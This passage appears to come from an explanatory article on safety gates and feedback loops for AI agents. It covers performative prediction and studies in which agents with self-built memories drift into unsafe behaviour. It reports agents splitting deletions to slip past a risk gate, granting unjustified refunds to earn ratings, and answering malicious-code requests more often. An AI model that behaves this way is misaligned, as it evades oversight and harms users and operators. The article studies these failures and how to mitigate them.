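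The agent acts in the simulated situations, so no ratios are needed. However, errors in the simulator can build up from step to step.

The simulator also favours situations where the new agent would probably take the actions that follow. In tests with one training run each, this improved the rankings. But a real environment doesn't adapt to the agent like this, so the method may distort the absolute scores. The method also requires access to the new agent's internal calculations, which rules out many commercial models.

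The four benchmarks covered answering questions, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. In most tests, Liu and colleagues created five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared how the versions ranked in the simulator with how they ranked in the real environment. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

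| Method | Mean rank correlation over six tests |
|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 0.82 |
| Reweighting, with weights rescaled to sum to one | 0.48 |
| Fitted-Q evaluation, a method that predicts future rewards | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust estimation | −0.15 |
| Plain reweighting | −0.61 |

Only the simulator had a positive correlation in all six tests. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the good scores for rescaled reweighting to ties caused by numerical errors.

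Five versions is a very small sample, though, and for one household test the 95% interval for the simulator's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking agents by how randomly they behave is also easier than choosing between two competent agents, which is what a company usually has to do. And a company can't learn from a correct ranking whether the better agent's harm rate is above or below 2%.

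### When the old agent's later steps shape the label

Even a perfectly recorded outcome can mislead a predictor, because it may depend on the old agent's later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls one form of this problem predictor-policy incoherence. It arises when a model chooses an agent's actions using predictions learned from less capable agents.

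They illustrate it with a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Picking three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later picks. Starting with a diamond and picking a heart later always loses.

Suppose the log comes from players who chose at random. Only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, because the rest picked a heart later. Half of those who started with a heart won. A predictor trained on this log will give a heart start the higher chance of winning, which is correct for those players. But a player who knows to keep picking diamonds would win every time by starting with one. More data from the same players wouldn't help, because the predictor is already accurate for them.

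The same problem can arise with an agent's log. Suppose the old agent lost data in 20% of its database moves because it forgot to copy the latest records to the new server. A predictor trained to link early steps with the final result would give the first command of a move a 20% risk. If the new agent always copies the records, its real risk may be far lower, but a gate using the old predictor would keep blocking it at the first command.

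The predictor can also understate the risk, which is the more dangerous error. This will happen if the old agent always checked its backups after that first command and the new agent doesn't.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem with information missing from the log. An expert trader buys a stock only when private information shows that it will rise, so every recorded purchase makes a profit. A model trained on these records predicts a profit even when it buys without that information. Similarly, if an old agent deleted folders only after a colleague had agreed in a chat that the log leaves out, deleting folders will look safe for any agent.

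A predictor of an action's immediate harm depends less on the old agent's later behaviour than a predictor of whole-task success, but the missing chat can still bias its estimates. To check for both problems, the company can start the new agent from logged situations in a sandbox, let it finish the task, and compare the results with the old labels.

Another remedy is to train the model on the outcomes of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, repeating this eventually leads to the best possible policy. In the card game, a model that imitates the random players' winning games starts with a diamond a third of the time, but from then on it always completes the set. Repeatedly imitating its own winning games raises the share of diamond starts to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. The proof assumes that the model can try its actions and see whether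 they succeed, but a gate may prevent this.

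## Retraining on outcomes the predictor has influenced

A gate's predictor can get worse when it retrains on outcomes it has affected, even though an agent that trains on the outcomes of its own actions can get better, as in the card game. For example, the predictor's predictions determine which deletions a person reviews, and those reviews prevent some of the harm that the next version would have learned from.

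### How a prediction gets into the next training set

A predictor can change an action's outcome. If a prediction of 5% leads a person to review a deletion, and they spot the mistake and fix it, the log records a harmless deletion. A predictor can also change which outcomes anyone sees, because a blocked deletion has no outcome to observe.

Third, the predictor can affect its later training data by changing what agents propose. Suppose the gate blocks the deletion of 500 files, at a predicted risk of 6%, but allows deletions of 50 files at a predicted 1% each. An agent can get the job past the gate by splitting it into ten parts, without reducing the total risk. The next training set will contain ten small deletions instead of one large one. The agent might split the job on a retry, or in later sessions if it remembers what worked.

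Fybish and Susnjak use Pagan and colleagues' finer classification, which has six types of feedback loop. The agent examples in the table are invented.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A reviewer corrects a deletion before it runs |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | Blocked deletions have no label |
| Sampling | How much data each group supplies | Frequent blocks drive the database team back to manual work |
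| Individual | The condition of the person or project | A block leaves a database move half finished, so the next command is riskier |
| Feature | An input to the predictor | Each block raises a "recent blocks" count, which raises the next score |
| Adversarial | How people or agents present themselves | An agent splits a large deletion into small ones |

Several types of influence can occur together, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, releasing a random sample of blocked actions supplies missing labels, but it doesn't stop an agent from splitting its deletions into smaller ones.

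### Repeated retraining and the stable point

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) treat the data as depending on the predictor in use. They study what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a predictor on the latest data, deploys it and collects the data that result. A stable point is a predictor that doesn't change when it is retrained on the data resulting from its own use.

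Suppose a risky kind of deletion causes harm 10% of the time if nobody reviews it. The gate sends a random share of these deletions to a reviewer, equal to eight times the predicted risk, and the reviewer catches every harmful one. The harm rate is then:

harm rate = 0.10 − 0.8 × prediction

The first predictor gives these deletions a 10% risk, which is correct if none are reviewed. The gate therefore reviews 80% of them, and the harm rate falls to 2%. After retraining on this result, the predictor gives a 2% risk, so the gate reviews only 16% and the harm rate rises to 8.4%. Later versions predict 8.4%, 3.3%, 7.4% and 4.1%. The swings shrink until the prediction settles at 0.10 / 1.8, or about 5.6%, which matches the actual harm rate.

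Suppose the gate instead reviews a share of actions equal to twelve times the predicted risk, so that the formula has 1.2 in place of 0.8. A stable point still exists, at about 4.5%, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. If the first prediction is 5%, the next are 4%, 5.2%, 3.8%, 5.5% and 3.4%. The swings keep growing until the predictions alternate between 0 and 10%. Anyone watching the monthly harm rate might blame the agent, although neither the agent nor its work has changed.

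Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

sensitivity × smoothness / convexity < 1, or εβ/γ < 1

Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data can move when the predictor changes by a given amount. Smoothness (β) limits how quickly the slope of the loss, which training follows, can change with the data or the predictor. Convexity (γ) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. For squared error, β and γ are both 2 and cancel out, leaving ε, which is 0.8 in the first version of the example and 1.2 in the second.

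When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.8, getting from 10% to within 0.1 percentage points of the stable point takes 18 retrainings. With monthly retraining, that is a year and a half, and the company may well have replaced the agent by then.

All of the proof's assumptions are necessary. For example, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a loss that is convex but not strongly convex (γ = 0), where retraining alternates between models forever, however weak the predictor's influence. The loss used in logistic regression is generally not strongly convex unless training adds a penalty on large coefficients.

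### Thresholds without a stable point

A gate with a fixed threshold may have no stable point. Suppose the gate reviews all deletions with a predicted risk of 2% or more, and reviewers again catch every harmful one. In the invented month, a predictor that gives deletions a 5% risk sends all 1,000 to review, and none causes harm. After retraining on that month's records, the predictor gives them 0%, so all 1,000 run and about 50 cause harm. The next version gives them 5% again. The company pays 2,000 dollars for reviews in one month and 5,000 dollars for harm in the next, an average of 3,500 dollars a month, whereas reviewing every deletion would cost 2,000 dollars a month.

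The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered a similar question in the 1950s and argued that forecasters can account for the effect of a public forecast and still be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that their argument requires only that outcomes vary continuously with the forecast. The threshold breaks this continuity, because the harm rate drops from 5% to 0 when the prediction reaches 2%.

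### Why stable does not mean best

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable predictor from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. In one of their examples, a forecast influences a biased coin. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the stable forecast is 72.2%, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly better average score, although the chance of heads is then only 72.5%. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs the small error.

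The gap is larger in the deletion example. Predicting 12.5% gives the best Brier score, 0.016, compared with 0.052 at the stable point. That prediction sends every deletion to review, which prevents all harm. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together when predictions have little influence. In this example, their bound on the distance is 1.6, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

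Using the stable predictor also costs more than reviewing every deletion. Out of 1,000 such deletions, 444 go to review at 2 dollars each and about 56 cause harm at 100 dollars each, for a total of about 6,400 dollars. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost 2,000 dollars. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but to the harm rate that remains after some deletions have been reviewed. Whether a deletion needs review depends on the harm rate without review, which is 10%, five times the company's threshold.

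A low loss isn't a safe goal for the company either, because a predictor that caused every deletion to do harm, and predicted that harm with probability 1, would have a perfect Brier score.

The company could instead predict what would happen if nobody acted on the prediction. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that, under its assumptions, such a predictor is stable under retraining, although it doesn't minimise the loss after deployment. It is easy to train in the deletion example because the gate picks deletions for review at random, so those that skip review still cause harm 10% of the time. If the gate reviewed the riskiest deletions first, the company would have to correct for that choice, as it does for blocked actions.

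### Calming the swings

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models an outcome as a fixed signal plus a multiple of the current prediction. The deletion example has the same form, with a signal of 10% and a feedback of −0.8 or −1.2. If training uses squared error and adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, each retraining gives:

new prediction = (signal + feedback × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

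This converges from any starting point exactly when the absolute value of the feedback is less than 1 + δ. A penalty of 0.5 is therefore enough to stop the growing swings at a feedback of −1.2. But the prediction then settles at 3.7% while the actual harm rate is 5.6%, because the penalty pulls every prediction towards zero. A gate would have to correct for this before comparing the prediction with a threshold. In this example, moving each prediction only halfway to the newly observed harm rate also stops the swings, and the prediction settles at the true stable point of 4.5%.

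Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to separate the signal from the feedback. If successive predictions are 10%, 2% and 8.4%, the first change is −8 points and the second is +6.4. Dividing the second by the first gives a feedback of −0.8. The signal is then 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 10%. Hardt uses these numbers to calculate the stable point directly, but the signal is more useful to a gate because it is the harm rate without reviews.

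The calculation assumes exact harm rates and an agent that doesn't change. With 1,000 deletions a month, chance typically moves a 5% rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so the method needs large changes in the predictions. Hardt also points out that if the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio of the changes no longer measures the feedback.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

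*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because it has side effects. The centre builds a model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner. Because the model had already predicted shorter survival for them, it appears even better at telling them apart from other patients.

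The same can happen when a company rations help for its agents. Suppose that, with a generous step limit, 100 report-writing tasks succeed 80% of the time and 100 database moves succeed 45% of the time. To save money, the company keeps the generous limit only for tasks with at least a 50% predicted chance of success. Reports are unaffected, but the database moves needed the extra steps, and their success rate falls to 10%. The predictor's AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.85, so a dashboard that tracked only AUROC would show an improvement.

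The opposite case is a self-defeating prediction. In the invented month, a predictor that ranks deletions above routine actions has an AUROC of 0.876 when every action runs. If the gate instead sends all deletions to reviewers who stop 80% of the harmful ones, they prevent 40 of the 50 accidents, and the AUROC drops to 0.71. The predictor scores lower because people used it to prevent accidents. A company that withdrew it for that reason would no longer prevent them.

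Whether a falling AUROC is a good sign depends on which actions the company reviewed before. If it previously reviewed nothing, the fall suggests that reviewing risky actions prevents harm. If it previously reviewed everything and now reviews only risky actions, the fall suggests more harm from the actions it no longer reviews. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting with two groups of patients, a fixed threshold and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions also appeared with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1.

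Lenert, Matheny and Walsh had already described the self-defeating case in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). The better a model and the resulting treatment work, the sooner the model will appear to deteriorate. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response, and recommend including the treatment in the model. For a gate, this means the training data should show whether a person reviewed each action and what the person changed.

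A simulation with data from 130,000 critical care patients at two American hospital systems supports the warning about refitting, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools*. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a summary by the University of Michigan health policy institute IHPI, explains that retraining can help at first but then degrade a model further, because treatment has disrupted the link between patients' symptoms and their outcomes. One model can also distort the data used to train another. If doctors prevent sepsis because of a sepsis model, they also prevent some deaths, and a new mortality model will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

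A company with several predictors could have this problem too. If one predictor triggers an automatic backup before risky deletions, a second one trained on customer complaints will learn that such deletions rarely lead to complaints. Its predictions would be wrong as soon as someone turned the backups off.

### Good calibration before and after deployment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if every patient gets the same treatment as before, or if the treatment changes only for patients on whom it has no effect.

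Suppose a predictor correctly gives deletions a 5% risk of harm before the company introduces reviews. If reviewers stop 80% of the harmful deletions, the observed rate of harm falls to 1%, and the predictor becomes badly calibrated because the reviews work. If they stop only 13.6%, the share that testers caught in Anthropic's study, the rate falls to 4.3%. With 1,000 deletions a month, that is hard to distinguish from 5%, so the predictor would still look well calibrated while the reviews achieved very little.

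The result covers only a model with two groups of patients. With more varied cases, a gate could help some actions and harm others that have the same score, without changing the average for that score. The result also applies only to a predictor that nobody has retrained. The stable predictor in the deletion example is calibrated in use and has cut the harm rate from 10% to 5.6%, but it would have been badly calibrated before the reviews began.

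A company therefore can't tell from calibration alone whether its gate helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Similarly, a company could randomly choose which teams' gates use the predictor and compare the harm rates across teams. Comparing harm rates before and after the predictor's launch gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

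### False alarms that turn into labels

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from intensive care to explain how updates can magnify a model's errors. A model wrongly predicts that a patient is terminally ill, and clinicians switch to palliative care. This may cause an early death, which is then recorded as if the model had been right. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines a feedback loop that raises the false positive rate by an amount that depends on how much clinicians trust the model.

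With agents, the loop can be even more direct, because a company may record a block as evidence of danger. Suppose the first predictor wrongly blocks 4% of harmless actions, and the company labels every blocked action "harm" in its log. The second predictor learns to block that 4% and wrongly blocks another 4% of the rest, for a total of 7.8%. If this continues, the fifth version blocks 18% of harmless actions. Tests against the log wouldn't reveal the problem, because the wrongly blocked actions are labelled "harm" there.

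The simplest fix is to leave the label of a blocked action empty. Adam and colleagues propose rules of thumb for discarding examples that may have the wrong label. But many of the actions a gate blocks really are dangerous, so a predictor trained without them has fewer dangerous examples to learn from. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning operations in healthcare, also advises attention to model complexity and the choice of threshold. A gate with a lower threshold blocks more actions, which produces more doubtful labels.

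### Audits that go where earlier audits found something

Predictive policing software sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes, and the crimes they discover there become data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each in another. Every day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

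Audits of agents can follow the same pattern. Suppose an auditor reads one session at a time and chooses between coding agents and finance agents in proportion to the serious faults found so far in each. If both kinds are equally faulty, the auditor should divide the work equally, but in the urn model the shares settle at levels that depend on early luck. If the auditor starts with one recorded fault for each kind, there is a one in five chance that one kind will end up with more than 90% of the audits.

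If the fault rates differ at all, the kind with the higher rate eventually gets all the audits. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the model ends up sending officers only to the area with the 11% rate. This result describes the limit of infinitely many audits. If the auditor started with ten past finds for each kind and had average luck, the audits would have to uncover hundreds of billions of faults before the kind with the 11% rate got 90% of the audits. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would take about 4,800 audits. When the rates differ only slightly, early luck is therefore the greater danger in practice.

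Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of the police, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Crimes that residents report cause less of this error, because residents can report them wherever the officers are. When reports and officers' discoveries had equal weight, the error was much smaller but didn't disappear. The paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of the police in that case.

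The correction is again inverse propensity weighting, which gives a discovery less weight when officers were more likely to be there. Suppose 900 of 1,000 audits go to finance agents, with a fault rate of 11%, and 100 go to coding agents, with a rate of 10%. The auditor finds 99 faults in finance and 10 in coding. Dividing each count by that group's share of the audits gives 99 / 0.9 = 110 and 10 / 0.1 = 100, which matches the ratio of the fault rates. The company can get the same ratio on average by randomly discarding 90% of the finance faults and 10% of the coding faults. It shouldn't apply this correction to user complaints, which don't depend on where the auditor looks.

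When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its simulated forecasts varied noisily around the right rates. The researchers assumed that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at the true rate. If an auditor misses half the faults in coding sessions, the corrected count for coding will still be half of what it should be.

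While the fault rates stay the same, an auditor would find the most faults by auditing only finance agents, but the gain is tiny. A thousand audits of finance agents would find 110 faults on average, compared with 109 if 100 of those audits went to coding agents instead. With those 100 audits, the company would notice if the coding agents got worse.

### Retraining with missing and shifting outcomes

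The correction for audits works only if every kind of session has some chance of an audit. A gate with a fixed threshold gives the actions it blocks no chance to run, and its decisions may also change the outcomes of other actions. Valdrighi and colleagues study both problems together, using lending as an example.

They first show how badly retraining on accepted cases can go, even when predictions don't affect outcomes. There are two types of applicant, and all of them would repay. Type −1 makes up 90% and type 1 makes up 10%. The lender's model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum, and calculates the probability of repayment as:

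probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ × type))

A higher θ raises the prediction for type 1 and lowers it for type −1. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0. But with any θ above 0, the lender accepts only type 1 and sees them all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum, where the error across all applicants is as large as the model allows. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants less than a 1% chance of repaying, although they all would.

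This model is unusually rigid, since it can't give both types a high probability. A more flexible model might avoid the error, but no one could tell from the accepted cases whether it had. Similarly, if a gate has only ever allowed deletions in temporary folders, no one can tell from the recorded outcomes whether its predictions are right for any other folder.

The proposed remedy keeps retraining but treats rejected cases cautiously:

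1. For accepted cases, training uses the ordinary loss, based on the recorded outcome.
2. For each rejected case, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment.
3. Training uses a loss for that case that is at least as high as the expected loss anywhere in this interval.
4. The lender puts the new model into use and repeats the process.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this cautious retraining keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable point that complete labels would give, provided that retraining with them would converge. If each cautious retraining differs from retraining with complete labels by at most κ, the long-run distance is at most κ / (1 − εβ/γ). When εβ/γ is 0.8, the limit is 5κ. The limit is smaller when the lender rejects fewer applicants or has narrower intervals. There is no proof that the model converges.

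The lender can narrow the intervals by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. The outcomes of accepted applicants then limit the plausible repayment chances of similar applicants who were rejected. The main version of the method also assumes that the chance of repayment for a given set of features doesn't depend on the model in use.

In a simulation based on American credit scores, loan decisions changed applicants' later scores, and the lender had to keep its average scores for two racial groups close together. Over 400 retrainings, the average interval for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. Of the methods tested, the cautious one came closest to the stable point that a lender who could see every outcome would reach. Training only on accepted applicants left the lender further from that point, and adding data from earlier rounds made almost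 no difference. A doubly robust estimator did worst and diverged, possibly because fixed thresholds violate its assumptions.

The researchers gave the method the true limit on how fast repayment rates can change between similar applicants. When they overstated this limit by 50%, the distance from the stable point grew from 0.212 to 0.282. Understating it by 50% reduced the distance to 0.159, although the intervals might then have missed some of the true rates. The average loss after deployment was 0.336 in every case, so these differences hardly affected the quality of the predictions.

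A real lender can't learn the limit from the applicants its threshold accepts, so Valdrighi and colleagues also tested a version that estimates it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The method may therefore still need some experimentation. It will probably also help less with deletions than with loans, because two folders can have nearly identical names, sizes and dates even though only one of them holds the last copy of a database. A limit that allowed for such pairs would be so loose that the intervals for blocked deletions would again run from almost 0 to 100%.

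## Agents that reuse a memory of their own outcomes

Many agents also learn from past outcomes without any training, by keeping a memory of earlier tasks and consulting it before new ones. A predictor changes only when someone retrains it, but one finished task can change how an agent with a memory handles the next, so this loop can run much faster than monthly retraining.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe agents that work roughly like this:

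1. The agent finishes a task and receives feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating.
2. A language model condenses the attempt into a short entry, which may be a reusable procedure or a lesson, and stores it.
3. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the entries that most resemble it and adds them to the agent's prompt.
4. The agent acts, and the result becomes another entry.

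The model's weights stay the same throughout. Some designs build the memory from a fixed set of tasks and then freeze it, while others keep adding to it during use.

A memory entry records only what the feedback measured. Like the labels in the company's log, it can omit an exposed password or harm that appears weeks later, but an agent can rely on the flawed entry the same day.

### How five-star refunds take over

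Suppose a shop's service agent handles refund requests in batches of 100, where 80 customers are entitled to a refund and 20 are not. If the agent refunds every request immediately, all 100 customers give five stars. If it checks each order first, half of the 80 entitled customers still give five stars, but the other half give fewer because they dislike the wait. The 20 customers it turns down also give fewer than five stars, so checking earns five stars only 40% of the time.

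The memory keeps the five-star cases from the latest batch. For each new request, the agent picks one at random and repeats the action taken in that case. In the first batch, it refunds at once in 10% of cases, which produces 10 five-star refunds and 36 five-star checks. In the next batch, it refunds at once in 10 of every 46 cases, or 22%. The share rises to 41%, 63%, 81% and 92% over the following four batches.

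Over these six batches, the share of five-star ratings rises from 46% to 95%, but unjustified refunds also rise, from 2 per batch to about 18. At 50 dollars each, they now cost the shop about 900 dollars per batch. The memory doesn't record that cost, and a manager who watched only the ratings would miss it.

The card player described earlier also improved by imitating its own successes, and it learned the best policy because winning was the real goal. The shop's goal is to give refunds to the right customers. If it counted a case as a success only when the agent made the right decision, checking would succeed every time and immediate refunds 80% of the time. The same copying would then reduce immediate refunds from 10% to about 3.5% over five further batches. But someone would have to do the checking the agent skipped to find out which immediate refunds were justified.

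### Tests with misleading ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real models behave like this. The paper calls it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself cause unintended harm.

The 40 cases, written for the study, cover sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past interactions, three successful and three failed, followed by a new request. The action rated highly in memory was wrong for that request. In one service case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund, because refunds had earned high scores. In a medical case, a user had a gunshot wound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

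Seven models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the memory, and in none when they didn't. In a run that human judges also checked, the AI judge counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 22 of the 70 finance responses were unsafe, compared with 63 of 70 in customer service. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training more strongly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 50 of the 70 medical responses were also unsafe.

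These percentages don't measure how often an agent would acquire a misleading memory by itself, because the researchers wrote the memories by hand. The service prompt also defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of 90 or higher, so an agent that pursued high scores was partly following its instructions.

In a second test, the agent built its own memory over 100 rounds with a simulated customer, and it answered ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This resembles the invented shop, except that a single case seems to have been enough to change the agent's behaviour. The test covers one scenario and one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the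 simulated customers may not resemble real ones. For example, under one published prompt, the customer gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent with no misleading ratings in its memory. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and condensed its attempts into strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code.

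Adding the memory to the agent's prompt lowered its refusal rate on these requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, the agent neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack. The agent also solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems with the memory, up from 46% without it.

The prompt with the memory also included an instruction to use the strategies for the current task, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the memories from that of the instruction.

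### Memories of harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at whether harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In the web tests, seven models built a memory from 812 ordinary browsing tasks. In the household tests, the memory came from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, and GPT-4o judged how many they carried out. The table shows five of the models.

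| Model | BrowserART (100 web tasks) | Agent-SafetyBench (657 web tasks) | SafeAgentBench (269 household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

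The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, including those for the two models not shown. Some increases are small enough that they could be chance on their own (Claude's increase on BrowserART was six tasks), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

In another set of tests, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. On household tasks, the researchers measured safety every 20 steps. The rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high, and it did not return to its starting level for any model.

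The evidence for a continuing decline is weaker because it comes from one model, Qwen3-32B. Over more than 800 steps, its rate of harmful tasks on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more tasks out of 657. The run suggests that the agent won't recover by itself, but most of the damage in these experiments happened early.

A longer prompt can also change a model's behavior, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Across five models on BrowserART, the average rate was 41.2% without memory, 53.4% with it and 42.6% with the longer instructions. Length therefore explains little of the increase. However, the example prompts with memories also include an instruction to discuss each entry "and then take action", which the example of the longer instructions lacks. Part of the increase may therefore come from the wording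 around the memories.

### Copying, a bias towards acting, or a bad success mark

Copying retrieved cases would explain how the agent in the invented shop behaves, but in the tests with harmless tasks, the memory held no harmful case to copy. In one example, a household agent has to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The three retrieved entries contain advice to activate key components, locate objects before moving them and break the task into steps, but nothing about fire. The agent cites all three and plans to put the lit candle in the cabinet.

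Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to a bias towards acting. A memory of completed chores contains many examples of how to proceed and none of when to stop. Two of their other results support this:

- Agents that retrieved more entries carried out more harmful tasks, although every entry was harmless.
- When the researchers added entries from 50 harmful tasks that the agent had refused, the rise in harmful actions was much smaller. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, as one would expect if refusals create a bias too.

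The researchers also had three annotators examine cases where the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The annotators attributed most of them to advice about carrying out tasks. But in 18% to 39% of the cases on household tasks, depending on the model, the response changed because the memory helped the agent write its plan in a valid format. The agent's earlier, wrongly formatted plans had counted as safe, so part of the measured decline in safety comes from the agent becoming more competent.

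The success mark can't explain the decline after harmless tasks, because even a perfect judge of safety would have approved the stored chores. Adding safety to the mark would have changed nothing there, but it matters in cases like the refunds, where the harmful action itself received the good rating.

An agent may resist one of these problems and still have the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the misleading-ratings test on 11 newer models. In thinking mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in 40 cases. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out more harmful tasks on all three benchmarks after building a memory from harmless ones.

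### Results with newer models

The other ten models in the test by Liu and colleagues were unsafe in 10% to 20% of cases without the memory and 62.5% to 80% with it. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 10% to 62.5%. Newer models still have the problem. But several of the researchers also worked on the original study and reused its design, so this isn't an independent replication. All ten models also failed 40% to 80% of the sales cases without any memory, so the memory isn't the only cause of their unsafe sales responses.

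*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed their tasks, but not on safety. In separate tests, they could change their standing instructions, their handling of memory, or their tools. The comparison runs used the same models but allowed none of these changes.

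Assistants that could change how they handled memory failed 89 of 240 safety tests. The unchanged assistants failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged assistant passed and the changed one failed. A fairer comparison covers every test tried during the search, for all three kinds of change. The changed assistants failed 32% of these and the unchanged ones 24%, although the search may have widened this gap too.

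Das and colleagues also found that memory failures often happened because an assistant had kept a piece of information but lost the context in which it applied, a cause that the earlier experiments didn't isolate. For example, an assistant's memory might keep the instruction to include insurance details when preparing for a medical appointment, but not the fact that they were only for the doctor. The assistant could then send them to an employer.

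### Warnings, refusals and monitoring

Shao and colleagues tried warning the agent in its prompt to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For coding, the warning also emphasised safety.

| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Malicious coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
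| Unsafe responses to misleading ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The warning recovered about 28% of the lost refusals and removed a similar share of the unsafe responses to misleading ratings. It did not reduce performance on the software problems, where the agent still solved 60%. The warning is therefore worth including, but an agent that refuses two thirds of requests for malicious code is still far less safe than one that refuses almost all of them. Liu and colleagues tried prompt-based mitigation on the newer models and described its effect as "highly limited".

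Storing refusals protects better against harmful requests, but the agent then completes fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, storing a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks gave results between those for each type alone. A company should not store completed harmful tasks to get this compromise, but it could vary how many refusals the agent retrieves and measure both safety and completed work at each level. Retrieving fewer entries of any kind is another simple option, though the agent may then benefit less from its memory.

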